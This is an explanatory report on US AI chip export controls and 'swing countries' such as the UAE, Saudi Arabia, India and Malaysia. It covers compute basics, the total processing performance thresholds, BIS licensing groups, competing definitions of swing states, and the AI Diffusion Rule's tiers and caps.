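# Swing countries in US AI export strategy: who is offered computing power, on what terms, and at what risk

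## Computing power as an export that can be granted or refused

Swing countries are countries aligned with neither the United States nor China whose choice of artificial intelligence (AI) supplier matters to both. The usual examples are the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, India, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. They mainly want compute from the United States, meaning computing power to train or run AI models. The US government can grant or refuse it because American law covers nearly every advanced AI chip in the world, including chips that never enter the United States. The government first used this power in 2022 to cut off China. It has since extended its policy to many other countries, partly to keep chips from reaching China through them and partly to win them over as customers. American policymakers disagree about how far to pursue each aim.

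### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and nearly all the work of building or using one is multiplying and adding them. An AI chip does far more of these calculations at once than an ordinary processor. The best-known is the H100, introduced by the American company Nvidia in 2022, and analysts often count other chips in "H100-equivalents". According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, the H100 sold for about $34,000 at release, and a project at the frontier of AI needs tens to hundreds of thousands of such chips.

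Training sets the numbers inside a model. The developer feeds it text, images or other data, measures the error in its output and adjusts the numbers slightly, over and over. This typically takes weeks on thousands of tightly connected chips. Running a trained model, called inference, takes far less computation per request, but the work recurs with every request. An operator can spread it over many smaller sites. A government that wants its hospitals and ministries to use AI therefore needs chips for inference or an account with a company that has them, while training a rival to the best American models requires a very large cluster.

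Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, bases a policy on this difference. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) proposes keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying partners elsewhere with compute below that level. The same H100 can train a model one week and answer questions the next, so in practice the distinction depends on how many chips are in one place and who controls them.

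Egan reports that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, but argues that chips still give the US leverage. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model a little over four months after its release, with much less compute than comparable Western models had needed. Egan says such efficiency gains help followers get to where the leader used to be, while each step beyond the frontier still takes more chips than the last, and anyone who has copied a good model still needs chips to serve it to users. DeepSeek's chief executive said his company's problem was the bans on chip shipments, not money. Egan's argument is stronger for China than for a swing country. A government content with last year's models needs less compute each year for the same service, so American leverage over it lasts only if its use of AI grows faster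 than the models' efficiency.

### Owning, hosting and renting

A government or local company can buy chips and install them in its own data center. It then decides who uses them and how to handle the data, but it must find the money, electricity and engineers, and it often needs an American export license.

Under a hosting arrangement, by contrast, a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google) builds a data center in the country, keeps ownership of the chips and sells their use to customers at home and abroad. The host country gets investment, faster connections and some legal control over the site, but it usually does not choose the customers.

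Users who rent computing power from abroad don't need to build anything. They send their work over a network to chips in another country and pay for the time they use. Their data leaves the country, and the supplier or its government can end the service. Advanced users rent too. Epoch AI notes in its data on chip ownership that most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they train and run their models on.

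A data center on a country's soil does not necessarily give its government a capability of its own, though governments easily assume it does. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes the positions that a country's companies hold in the AI supply chain from the activity on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions while Switzerland hosts one, whereas Vietnam hosts four and its companies hold one. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link is enough on its own to establish government control.

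US export controls developed around the shipment of chips, but a Chinese company can rent time on chips in Malaysia without shipping any. As of April 2026, according to Epoch AI, US rules generally permitted Chinese customers to use cloud compute outside China. The November 2026 rule requires licenses for many such arrangements. It aims to align protections on remote access with "existing controls on the physical shipment" of American technology, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

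### Why American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Compute is easier to control than most other inputs to AI. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, summarizes the usual reasons. Large training runs can be detected because they need physical sites that draw a lot of power, governments can deny buyers access to chips, and chip performance can be measured and used in rules. Ideas and software are harder to detect, withhold and measure.

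The supply chain is also very narrow. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounted for over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Like most chip designers, Nvidia has no chip factories. It sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the specialized memory these chips use, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon.

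A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to a buyer in Abu Dhabi never leaves an American port, so an ordinary export law would not cover it. The foreign direct product rule extends US export regulations to items made abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose major equipment is itself a product of such technology. TSMC's plants depend on American manufacturing tools, and chip designers depend on American design software. The version of the rule for advanced computing also requires that the chip exceed set performance limits and be going to a listed destination or to a company headquartered in certain countries. If these conditions are met, the seller needs permission from the US government, whatever the seller's nationality. A manufacturer that ignored the rule would risk penalties and the loss of American tools it needs.

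The main exception is China's own production. Huawei built a separate manufacturing chain for its Ascend chips after US controls cut it off from TSMC. Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

### How the rules measure a chip

Since October 2023, the performance limits have been based on total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, which is the number of binary digits in the numbers being processed. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

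For the H100 in its most powerful version, Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That number assumes a shortcut called sparsity, in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. The US rules count performance without the shortcut, which is half as much, or about 1,979 trillion. The calculation is then:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The same chip performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989.5 × 16 also comes to 15,832. Halving the bit length roughly doubles a chip's speed, so multiplying the speed by the bit length cancels most of the difference between formats. This stops a seller from shrinking the figure by quoting a different format.

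A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest control category. So does a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 if it delivers that performance from a small enough area of silicon. This second rule prevents buyers from assembling the same power out of many small, dense chips. Nvidia's older A100, at 4,992, is just above the first threshold. Nvidia designed the H20, at 2,368, to stay below the limits so it could sell the chip in China, and the US government extended the controls to it separately in April 2025.

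The H20 also shows a weakness in TPP, which measures a chip's arithmetic performance but not its memory. Running a large language model often depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory than on how fast it can multiply, and the H20 moves data faster than the H100. A limit based on TPP therefore restricts training models more than running them.

### Licenses and country groups

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. An export license is permission from BIS to ship a controlled item to a given country or customer. The applicant describes the item, the buyer and the intended use. BIS then reviews the request with other departments and approves it, approves it with conditions, or refuses it.

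Whether a sale needs a license depends heavily on lists of countries. Group D lists countries that raise some concern for the United States, with a numbered column for each type of concern, and a country can appear in several columns. Column D:1 covers national security and has included Vietnam and Kazakhstan. D:4 covers missile technology. D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) widened the chip controls in October 2023, it applied them to countries in all three columns, except those also on either of two lists of favored partners. The UAE and Saudi Arabia came under chip licensing because they were in D:4. India, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil were in none of the three columns.

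Exports that require a license can still be approved. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for D:5 countries and Macau, and a presumption of approval for most other destinations. An applicant's chances can change while the license requirement stays the same. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. For approval under that policy, the Bureau requires an outside laboratory to test every shipment, the recipient to check its customers' identities, and the applicant to list remote users connected to China, Russia and several other countries.

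License requirements depend on where a buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in a D:5 country has needed a license for advanced chips even when its data center is elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters in guidance of May 31 that this requirement was still in force. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a license at a time when a Malaysian company did not.

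All of this assumes that someone can find out where the chips end up, but a license gives Washington much more control over the sale than over what happens to the chips afterward. Ansari points out that export controls depend on verifying how chips are used after the sale, detecting diversion (the passing on of chips to a prohibited buyer) and blocking remote use by banned customers, but don't themselves provide the means to do any of these.

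### What a gigawatt means

Companies and governments often state a data center's size in electricity instead of chips. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI, so one gigawatt, a billion watts, could power about a million chips. The real number is lower because cooling, networking and the rest of the servers also need power. At the H100's release price, a million chips would cost $34 billion, not including the building. The world's AI data centers had a total capacity of some tens of gigawatts by late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. The five-gigawatt campus that the UAE and the United States announced for Abu Dhabi in May 2025 is very large by comparison.

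Spare electricity also gives some swing countries leverage, even if they make no chips, because American companies need it. The Carnegie Endowment reports that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly constrain developers in the United States, while the Gulf states court them with energy and capital.

### Where the world's compute is

Of the AI compute that buyers have acquired since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves a little under a fifth for everyone else, including Europe, Japan, South Korea and all the swing countries. The American share is growing and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何映辰, 2026), which uses the same data. China's share is larger when measured by number of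 chips, about 18%, because many of its chips are weaker models.

These estimates rest mainly on customs records, which work well here because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. An older method, which adds up known computing clusters, gave a similar American share. By Epoch AI's count, it was about three-quarters in May 2025, with China at 15%. But the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used this older method, covered only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds. Smuggling makes China's total even less certain. The American share is more reliable because two quite different methods gave similar results.

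Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A Microsoft data center in Abu Dhabi counts toward the UAE's share by location but America's share by ownership, so a deal that spreads compute abroad may leave US companies in control of it.

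World computing capacity is growing so fast that any figure for a share of it soon goes out of date. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that pace continues, a swing country that waits two years for a license would need about ten times as many chips to hold the same share. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counted sixty or so very large AI data centers in operation or under construction in July 2026, three of them in China.

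### Main dates

- **October 2022:** BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- **October 2023:** BIS extends the license requirement to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including the Gulf states.
- **January 2025:** The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which caps chip exports to most countries.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the new requirements of the AI Diffusion Rule, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* recounts.
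- **November 2026:** BIS requires licenses for data centers that supply significant compute to Chinese companies, and for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

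## Which countries count as swing countries

US export rules sort countries into lettered groups and do not use the term "swing country". In the early 2010s, foreign policy writers borrowed the term from American elections, and its meaning has changed several times since. Their lists of swing countries share a few names, such as India and Brazil, but differ on many others because the writers had different purposes.

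### From elections to foreign policy

In US presidential elections, most states reliably choose the same party, and campaigns spend most of their time and money on the few that could go either way. In *Global Swing States*, Kliman and Fontaine (2012) applied this idea to diplomacy, arguing that American attention to Brazil, India, Indonesia and Turkey (now officially Türkiye) would be especially worthwhile. All four wanted to change the international order without scrapping it. A Brazilian observer quoted in the report said that Brazil "wants to expand its room in the house, not tear the house down". The four countries were also gaining influence, and had large, growing economies, democratic governments and central positions in or between regions.

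Kliman and Fontaine used "international order" to mean the existing arrangements on trade, finance, the seas, nuclear weapons and human rights. A swing state could help maintain these arrangements, leave that to others or obstruct them. In 2012 they saw no country, including China, with both the power and the ambition to build a rival system. They expected the four swing states to act separately, and the German broadcaster DW warned in its coverage against treating them alike.

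*The rise of geopolitical swing states*, written by Jared Cohen for the investment bank Goldman Sachs in May 2023, focuses on competition between the United States and China. It defines swing states as relatively stable countries that have global agendas independent of Washington and Beijing, and the will and means to carry them out. They choose a side issue by issue, but can do so only while the two powers avoid all-out war, which would make the choice a matter of survival rather than preference.

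Cohen sorted these countries into four overlapping categories:

- countries with an advantage in a critical supply chain, such as India, Brazil, Indonesia, Taiwan and the Netherlands
- countries that attract production companies are relocating, such as Vietnam and Mexico
- countries with a lot of capital to invest abroad, such as the Gulf states, Norway and Singapore
- developed economies whose leaders have global visions of their own, such as Germany, France and South Korea

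This list is too broad for export policy, though it is useful to a bank whose clients want to know which governments have room to act. Germany, France, Norway and the Netherlands belong to NATO, and Taiwan depends on the United States for its defense. They may disagree with Washington about trade with China, but they are unlikely to move their most important computing to Chinese suppliers.

In *Global Swing States and the New Great Power Competition* (Center for a New American Security, 2025), Fontaine and Gibbs McKinley kept the original four countries and added Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Each of the six is "multi-aligned", meaning that it maintains ties with the United States, Russia and China and does not want to commit to one of them. Saudi Arabia is a monarchy, so democracy was no longer a condition.

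The UAE is missing from that list, although it is among the largest foreign buyers that American AI policy deals with. *Fulcrums of Order*, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, lists eight "hinge states": the same six plus Mexico and the UAE. Neither list includes Malaysia or Vietnam. Both projects looked for countries with enough influence to affect the world order, but a country can matter a great deal to the chip trade without that much influence.

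### How the term reached AI

In *The AI Export Dilemma* (2024), Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment used the term "swing countries" for those that the United States might court with chips, data centers and models. He had interviewed dozens of people in companies, universities and governments, including in Abu Dhabi, Bangalore and Riyadh. He named India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE as countries that a policy of supplying only close allies would exclude. Compared with those allies, they were less aligned with American interests and had stronger ties to American adversaries and more transactional foreign policies. He expected the same questions to arise for Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria.

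Later lists vary with the policy they are used to support. Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) proposes concentrating American support on Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, where demand is likely to grow and American companies already have some foothold. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* reports that supporters of the 2025 Gulf agreements credit them with pulling "key swing states" away from China.

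The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, set numerical thresholds when it advised the Commerce Department on where to promote AI exports. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* starts with countries that have more than 50 million people and a projected 2030 economic output above $150 billion. They must also score at least 50% on the technology part of the China Index, a measure of Chinese influence, and be hedging between Washington and Beijing. The last condition rules out American adversaries and members of the G7 and the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

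Eleven countries meet the criteria. IFP then drops Mexico, where the United States already has strong leverage, and Pakistan, whose economic ties to China may be too strong. It also leaves India off its priority list because China is not a major competitor there and American companies are investing without government help.

The thresholds give odd results as a definition. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia all have fewer than 50 million people, yet IFP mentions Malaysia among the "large" swing states. The thresholds make more sense as a way to decide how to spend a limited budget, because a country that American companies are already winning over does not need a subsidy, however important it is.

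### Tran's technological swing states

In *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics offers a theory of how countries between the two powers gain influence over AI. Tran defines technological swing states as countries that have substantial technical and political capacity but cannot impose rules on the whole system. They get their leverage from flexibility and from acting as go-betweens.

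A swing country has some of four attributes: strong research, companies and skilled people; an important place in a technology supply chain; control of infrastructure such as data centers, satellites and undersea cables; and influence in the bodies that write technical standards and rules.

The argument is that the United States and China cannot reliably check each other's AI capabilities or promises, because even developers only partly understand how large AI models work, and companies and governments have reasons to keep the details secret. Oversight therefore shifts to things that outsiders can check, such as audits, certificates and disclosure rules. A country whose institutions both sides trust can provide these and translate between different sets of rules.

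Tran illustrates this with three countries, including South Korea, which delays and hedges. South Korea was projected to make over 60% of the world's memory chips in 2025, and in 2024 it sent more than half its chip exports to China despite being an American ally. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, Seoul won exemptions for the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix, which gave the companies time to adjust.

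Singapore cooperates with different powers on particular tasks without joining a bloc. It hosts large data centers run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and industry groups have used its 2019 AI governance framework as a template. India tries to change what the negotiations are about. As host of the 2023 G20 summit, it moved the discussion of AI toward development and inclusion, and Tran finds similar language in later international talks.

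The study identifies ways a country might gain influence, but it cannot show how often they work, because all three countries it examines gained some influence. A country with the same attributes but no influence would be a better test. A state needs only some of the attributes, so many mid-sized advanced economies would qualify. Tran acknowledges that the study leaves out the UAE, Brazil and Indonesia and includes little about companies, and does not present the argument as a full causal theory.

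South Korea is also an awkward example of a swing country. It is a treaty ally, and the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put it in the most trusted tier. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was signaling that it might revoke the exemptions for the Chinese plants, the main concession that Seoul had won. If Washington can withdraw them, the case shows American leverage over South Korea at least as clearly as South Korean leverage over the United States.

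The larger problem for compute is that influence over rules does not guarantee access to chips. Singapore has the strongest reputation for AI governance of the three, but it still came under the new American license requirement in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026).

### Four tests

A definition of "swing country" for export policy needs to cover why Washington would want to supply a country, why it might hesitate, and what the country could do if refused. The existing lists suggest four tests.

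Political alignment comes first because it separates swing countries from allies and adversaries. A swing country has working relations with both powers and no commitment to either that decides which technology it uses. A formal alliance is strong evidence against swing status but does not rule it out. Türkiye belongs to NATO, yet Kliman and Fontaine, CNAS and CSIS all include it on their lists. It often acts independently, as when it declined to back further economic sanctions on Iran.

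The country must also have something that the United States or its companies want, such as energy, money, land, talent, a market or a location. The Gulf states have cheap energy, sovereign wealth funds that spend heavily, and governments in a hurry to diversify their economies, according to the online magazine War on the Rocks. The Middle East Institute argues that the Gulf could become a third major center of compute, after the United States and China, and one tied to American firms. But valuable resources are not always enough. Cohen does not count the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has the world's largest cobalt deposits, because conflict and corruption keep its government from using them to its advantage.

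A third consideration is whether the country has another supplier. An American refusal may send it to China if it does, but otherwise Washington can take its time and ask for more. In late 2024 Winter-Levy judged that China could not make enough advanced chips for its own needs and was unlikely to export many. But a government that wants AI services may not need to import chips. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, notes that Chinese cloud companies are expanding in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, with Alibaba adding services in Malaysia and the Philippines. Any assessment of a country's alternatives therefore has to cover cloud services and models as well as hardware.

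A country's exposure to diversion affects the terms Washington will offer it, but does not make it a swing country. Diversion here includes remote access as well as smuggling. Southeast Asia has been a major transshipment point for chips bound for China, according to IFP. *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, describes the November 2026 rule as an attempt to close a loophole that Chinese firms use.

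The table shows how nine countries fare on the tests. Where there is no direct evidence of diversion, American licensing decisions serve as a rough guide to how Washington sees the risk.

| Country | Political alignment | What it brings | Another supplier | Exposure to diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | CSIS: moves between Western alliances and rival powers | War on the Rocks: cheap energy and sovereign wealth | War on the Rocks: Microsoft's deal pushed the AI company G42 away from Huawei | Winter-Levy: advocates of tight controls fear Chinese espionage |
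| Saudi Arabia | CNAS: multi-aligned | Cohen: oil, capital and location | Winter-Levy: joint ventures with Alibaba and SenseTime | Winter-Levy: same fear of espionage |
| India | CNAS: multi-aligned | Tran: AI engineers and a large software industry | IFP: China is not a major competitor | The Straits Times: not among the five countries in the 2026 rule |
| Malaysia | IFP: hedges between the two powers | CNA: part of a booming regional data center industry | CSET: Alibaba is expanding its cloud services | The Straits Times: Chinese companies train models on chips there |
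| Indonesia | IFP: relies on the US for security and China for investment | Kliman and Fontaine: a market of about 249 million people in 2012 | IFP: Chinese money in telecoms and undersea cables | CNA: faces tighter limits under the 2026 rule |
| Brazil | CNAS: multi-aligned | Cohen: Latin America's largest economy | IFP: closer ties with China on AI | The Straits Times: needs licenses under the 2026 rule |
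| Vietnam | Cohen: a key US partner that trades heavily with China | Cohen: labor and a location for manufacturing | IFP: Chinese firms are expanding across the region | IFP: the region is a transshipment point |
| Türkiye | CNAS: multi-aligned | Kliman and Fontaine: location between Europe and the Middle East | CNAS: has ties with China that could provide one | The Straits Times: not among the five countries in the 2026 rule |
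| Kazakhstan | On neither the CNAS nor the CSIS list | A small market, below the population floor set by IFP | CSET: Chinese cloud firms are expanding beyond Southeast Asia | Bureau of Industry and Security: in license group D:1 under the 2023 rule |

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the strongest claim to be swing countries. They can pay for very large data centers and power them, and both have had the option of working with Chinese companies. Saudi Arabia kept that option more open. At the end of 2024, Winter-Levy noted a recent Saudi investment of $400 million in the Chinese AI company Zhipu. By then, the Emirati company G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei equipment.

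India can bargain because American companies want its engineers and customers. It is a swing country in diplomacy, but a threat to buy Chinese AI would not be very credible. A policy designed only to keep China out would give India less attention than its size deserves, as IFP's list shows.

Chinese demand makes data centers in Malaysia profitable, but it also makes American officials suspicious of them. Quartz (2026) reports that the licensing guidance of May 2026 was prompted partly by the question of whether Chinese AI companies operating in countries such as Malaysia had been able to get high-end processors. Brazil and Indonesia have larger home markets, so they depend less on foreign customers.

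The evidence is thinner in the last rows. Vietnam's appeal is mostly in manufacturing, which is little indication of its need for AI chips. For Türkiye and India, the diversion entries show only that Washington has not singled them out. Kazakhstan is the most doubtful case. It borders Russia and China and belongs to a Russian-led military alliance. It has energy and land but lacks the market or capital that gives the larger countries their bargaining power.

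### Singapore, Israel and Poland

Singapore is not a treaty ally of the United States, but it works closely with Washington on defense. It joined the financial sanctions on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. It also remains deeply connected to China, as Cohen points out, and its wealth depends on trade with everyone.

The 2026 rule therefore put Singapore's government in an uncomfortable position. The government described Singapore as a "trusted international business hub" and said it does not condone companies that use their association with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Officials were still studying the rule's effects. Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end the region's data center boom.

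The risk that chips will be diverted through Singapore is enough to explain the license requirement. A trading hub with many foreign companies can be a route to China even if its government is friendly. Singapore is better treated as a close partner with a diversion problem than as a country whose loyalty is contested. Better customs checks and customer screening would address that problem, but offering Singapore more chips to win it over would not.

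Israel and Poland are clearer cases. The AI Diffusion Rule put both in its middle tier, which capped their chip imports. Yet Poland is a NATO member that relies on the alliance against Russia, and Israel receives large amounts of American military aid. Neither could realistically rely on China for its most sensitive computing. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule created a worldwide license requirement. The rule eased the terms for a short list of allies, and the middle tier consisted of the countries left after the government had picked out its most trusted partners and its adversaries.

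Being in that tier is therefore poor evidence that a country is a swing country, but it can still damage relations. A month before the rule came out, Winter-Levy quoted an industry source who called country caps a "trustometer", a public measure of how much the United States trusts each state. A low cap might give a swing country a reason to look for other suppliers. Poland and Israel had few alternatives, but they had more reason than a swing country to feel insulted.

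### Countries with little to bargain with

Many poor countries are aligned with neither the United States nor China and could use a Chinese supplier, but they have little that American AI companies need. IFP points out that many lack stable electricity and internet connections, and that their governments often do not know what they want AI for. It cites a one-gigawatt data center that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled. Projects of this size also need customers for their computing power.

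These countries are still worth courting, partly because their populations and economies are growing fast. IFP warns that China could win them with modest packages of chips and other technology, since they do not need large clusters. It suggests that the United States offer smaller packages too, but turn to most of these markets only after its first deals elsewhere have succeeded. Their governments can also offer votes at the United Nations and military access, which Winter-Levy lists among the concessions Washington might seek in return for compute.

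A poor country may receive offers and still have little say over their terms. A new resource can change this quickly. Cohen gives the example of Guyana, which found up to 11 billion barrels of recoverable oil and could become a swing state if it manages the revenue well.

### The objection to the label

Critics of the term object that it makes countries sound like prizes. A swing state matters in an American election because one of two candidates will win it. If officials think of Indonesia this way, they will ask whether Washington or Beijing is ahead there and may never ask what Indonesia wants to do with AI. The comparison also makes the choice sound more final than it is, since a government can buy American chips, run a Chinese model on them and use a local company for its public services.

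Cohen's definition excludes countries that lack their own agenda or the ability to pursue it. *For the world's swing countries, all geopolitics is local* (2023), a comment piece in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, took up his term and emphasized countries' willingness to set their own course. CNAS tells American officials to treat each country as important in its own right and "not simply as a pawn in great power competition".

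These answers meet only part of the objection. The same CNAS report calls on Washington to encourage swing states to support American principles of international order and to deny advantages to China and Russia. It treats the swing states' own interests mainly as something that "can ultimately align" with American ones. CSIS's *Rising States, the Global South, and Great Power Competition* goes further by starting with expert studies of what each of its eight countries wants and how it hopes to achieve it.

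The countries' own aims directly affect what AI technology they will buy. According to IFP, most want American technology without becoming dependent on it, so it advises the US government to stop talking about American "dominance" when it promotes exports abroad. These countries may reject an offer that would tie them permanently to one supplier, even if its chips are better.

The label can also obscure how US policy affects these countries' alignment. CNAS (2025) argued in October that the Trump administration had made relations with Brazil, India and South Africa significantly worse than they needed to be. It warned that BRICS, which includes all three countries as well as China and Russia, could become a more active anti-Western bloc.

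## Licenses and caps by country, 2023 to 2025

Between October 2023 and May 2025, the US government tried twice to control chip sales to countries other than China. It first required licenses for countries already on its lists of security concerns. Fifteen months later it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped sales to most of the world. The license requirement affected the Gulf states but not India, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil. The caps would have been a serious loss for those four countries, but the rule would have made some purchases easier for the Gulf states.

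### The October 2023 license requirement

The controls of October 2022 stopped direct shipments to China but left most other countries free to import. According to Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), US officials worried that Chinese institutions might be renting chips in foreign data centers, or building data centers abroad through shell companies. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the license requirement to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, effective November 17. The bureau cited the risk of diversion from these countries to China and Macau.

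*Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists 22 countries that came under the license requirement although they were not under an arms embargo. They include all six Gulf monarchies, Vietnam, Pakistan, Egypt and the five former Soviet republics of Central Asia. India, Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil and Türkiye are not on this list or on the longer one in *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

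The country groups poorly predicted where Chinese companies would look for chips, because they were based on concerns such as missile technology that have little to do with that search. Malaysia, where Chinese companies later trained models, could still import chips without a license.

The terms were lenient on paper, since the Bureau presumed that it would approve most applications from outside the embargoed countries. But according to the Carnegie Endowment, the US government granted some licenses for the UAE only after months of negotiation, in which the Emirati company G42 gave up its Chinese investments and Huawei equipment. The government can thus bargain even over licenses it expects to grant. The Biden administration considered the result a success, but such negotiations were too slow to repeat for every country and deal.

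### Three tiers

The Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), extended the license requirement for the most powerful class of AI chips to every country, with exceptions. Earlier controls had aimed to keep even small numbers of chips out of particular countries. The new rule aimed to confine the very large clusters that train frontier models to the United States and a few allied countries, while letting smaller quantities of chips go almost anywhere.

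Commentators soon called the resulting groups of countries tiers. Tier 1 consisted of 18 partners: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Spain, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The Bureau said their governments had measures against diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. Buyers based there could import chips without a license if they certified that they would not pass the chips on to companies from other countries, or rent them to such companies for training frontier models.

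Tier 3 covered the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, whose position did not change. Tier 2 covered all countries outside tiers 1 and 3, including every swing country. A company's treatment depended on where it was headquartered as well as where its data center was, so a Malaysian company with a data center in Germany would not have received tier 1 treatment.

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that training produces. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have required a license, which the Bureau would by default have refused to companies from outside tier 1. No existing model exceeded that threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The rule did not restrict open-weight models, and customers in tier 2 could still have used the most advanced closed models over a network.

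### Limits for tier 2

Buyers in tier 2 had several ways to get chips, each with its own limit. The rule sets most of these limits in total processing performance (TPP). The table shows them as numbers of H100s, each with a TPP of 15,832.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any one buyer, each calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | All other buyers in a country together, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
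| Ordinary licenses after a government agreement | The same | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| National validated end user | One approved company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | Approved companies based in the US or tier 1 | 7% of the company's own compute in any one tier 2 country | Depends on the company |

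The ordinary national cap attracted the most attention:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* estimates that this many H100s would have cost about $1.25 billion. The cap was a single total for three years. The Bureau would presume approval until a country's licensed chips reached the cap, then refuse further applications. Chips imported before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting. Applicants had to submit a purchase order, and a license would generally last one year instead of the usual four, which made it harder for a company to reserve part of the cap for chips it might never buy. Because the system was first come, first served, CSIS expected governments to step in and decide which projects got the chips.

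A government could raise its country's cap by up to 100% if it gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says these agreements align the partner's export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. The regulations' list of countries that had given such assurances was empty when the rule came out.

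Small orders needed no license and did not count toward the cap. The White House said most chip orders qualified, especially those from universities and medical institutions. The limit on these orders applied to the buyer's ultimate parent company, so a company could not multiply it by setting up subsidiaries, and the seller had to ship directly instead of going through a distributor. Even so, ten unrelated companies buying the maximum in each of three years would have brought in 807 million TPP, slightly more than the whole national cap.

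### Validated end users

The largest quantities went to validated end users, data center operators that the US government has vetted in advance and that no longer need a license for each shipment. The Bureau opened this status to data centers in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule later split it into universal and national versions.

A company based in the United States or tier 1 could apply for universal status, which would let it build data centers in any country outside tier 3. The Bureau of Industry and Security allowed such a company to place no more than 25% of its computing power outside the United States and tier 1, and no more than 7% in any single tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American hyperscaler with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States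 and could have placed up to 70,000 in Malaysia. Those 70,000 would have exceeded Malaysia's own cap, but they would not have counted toward it.

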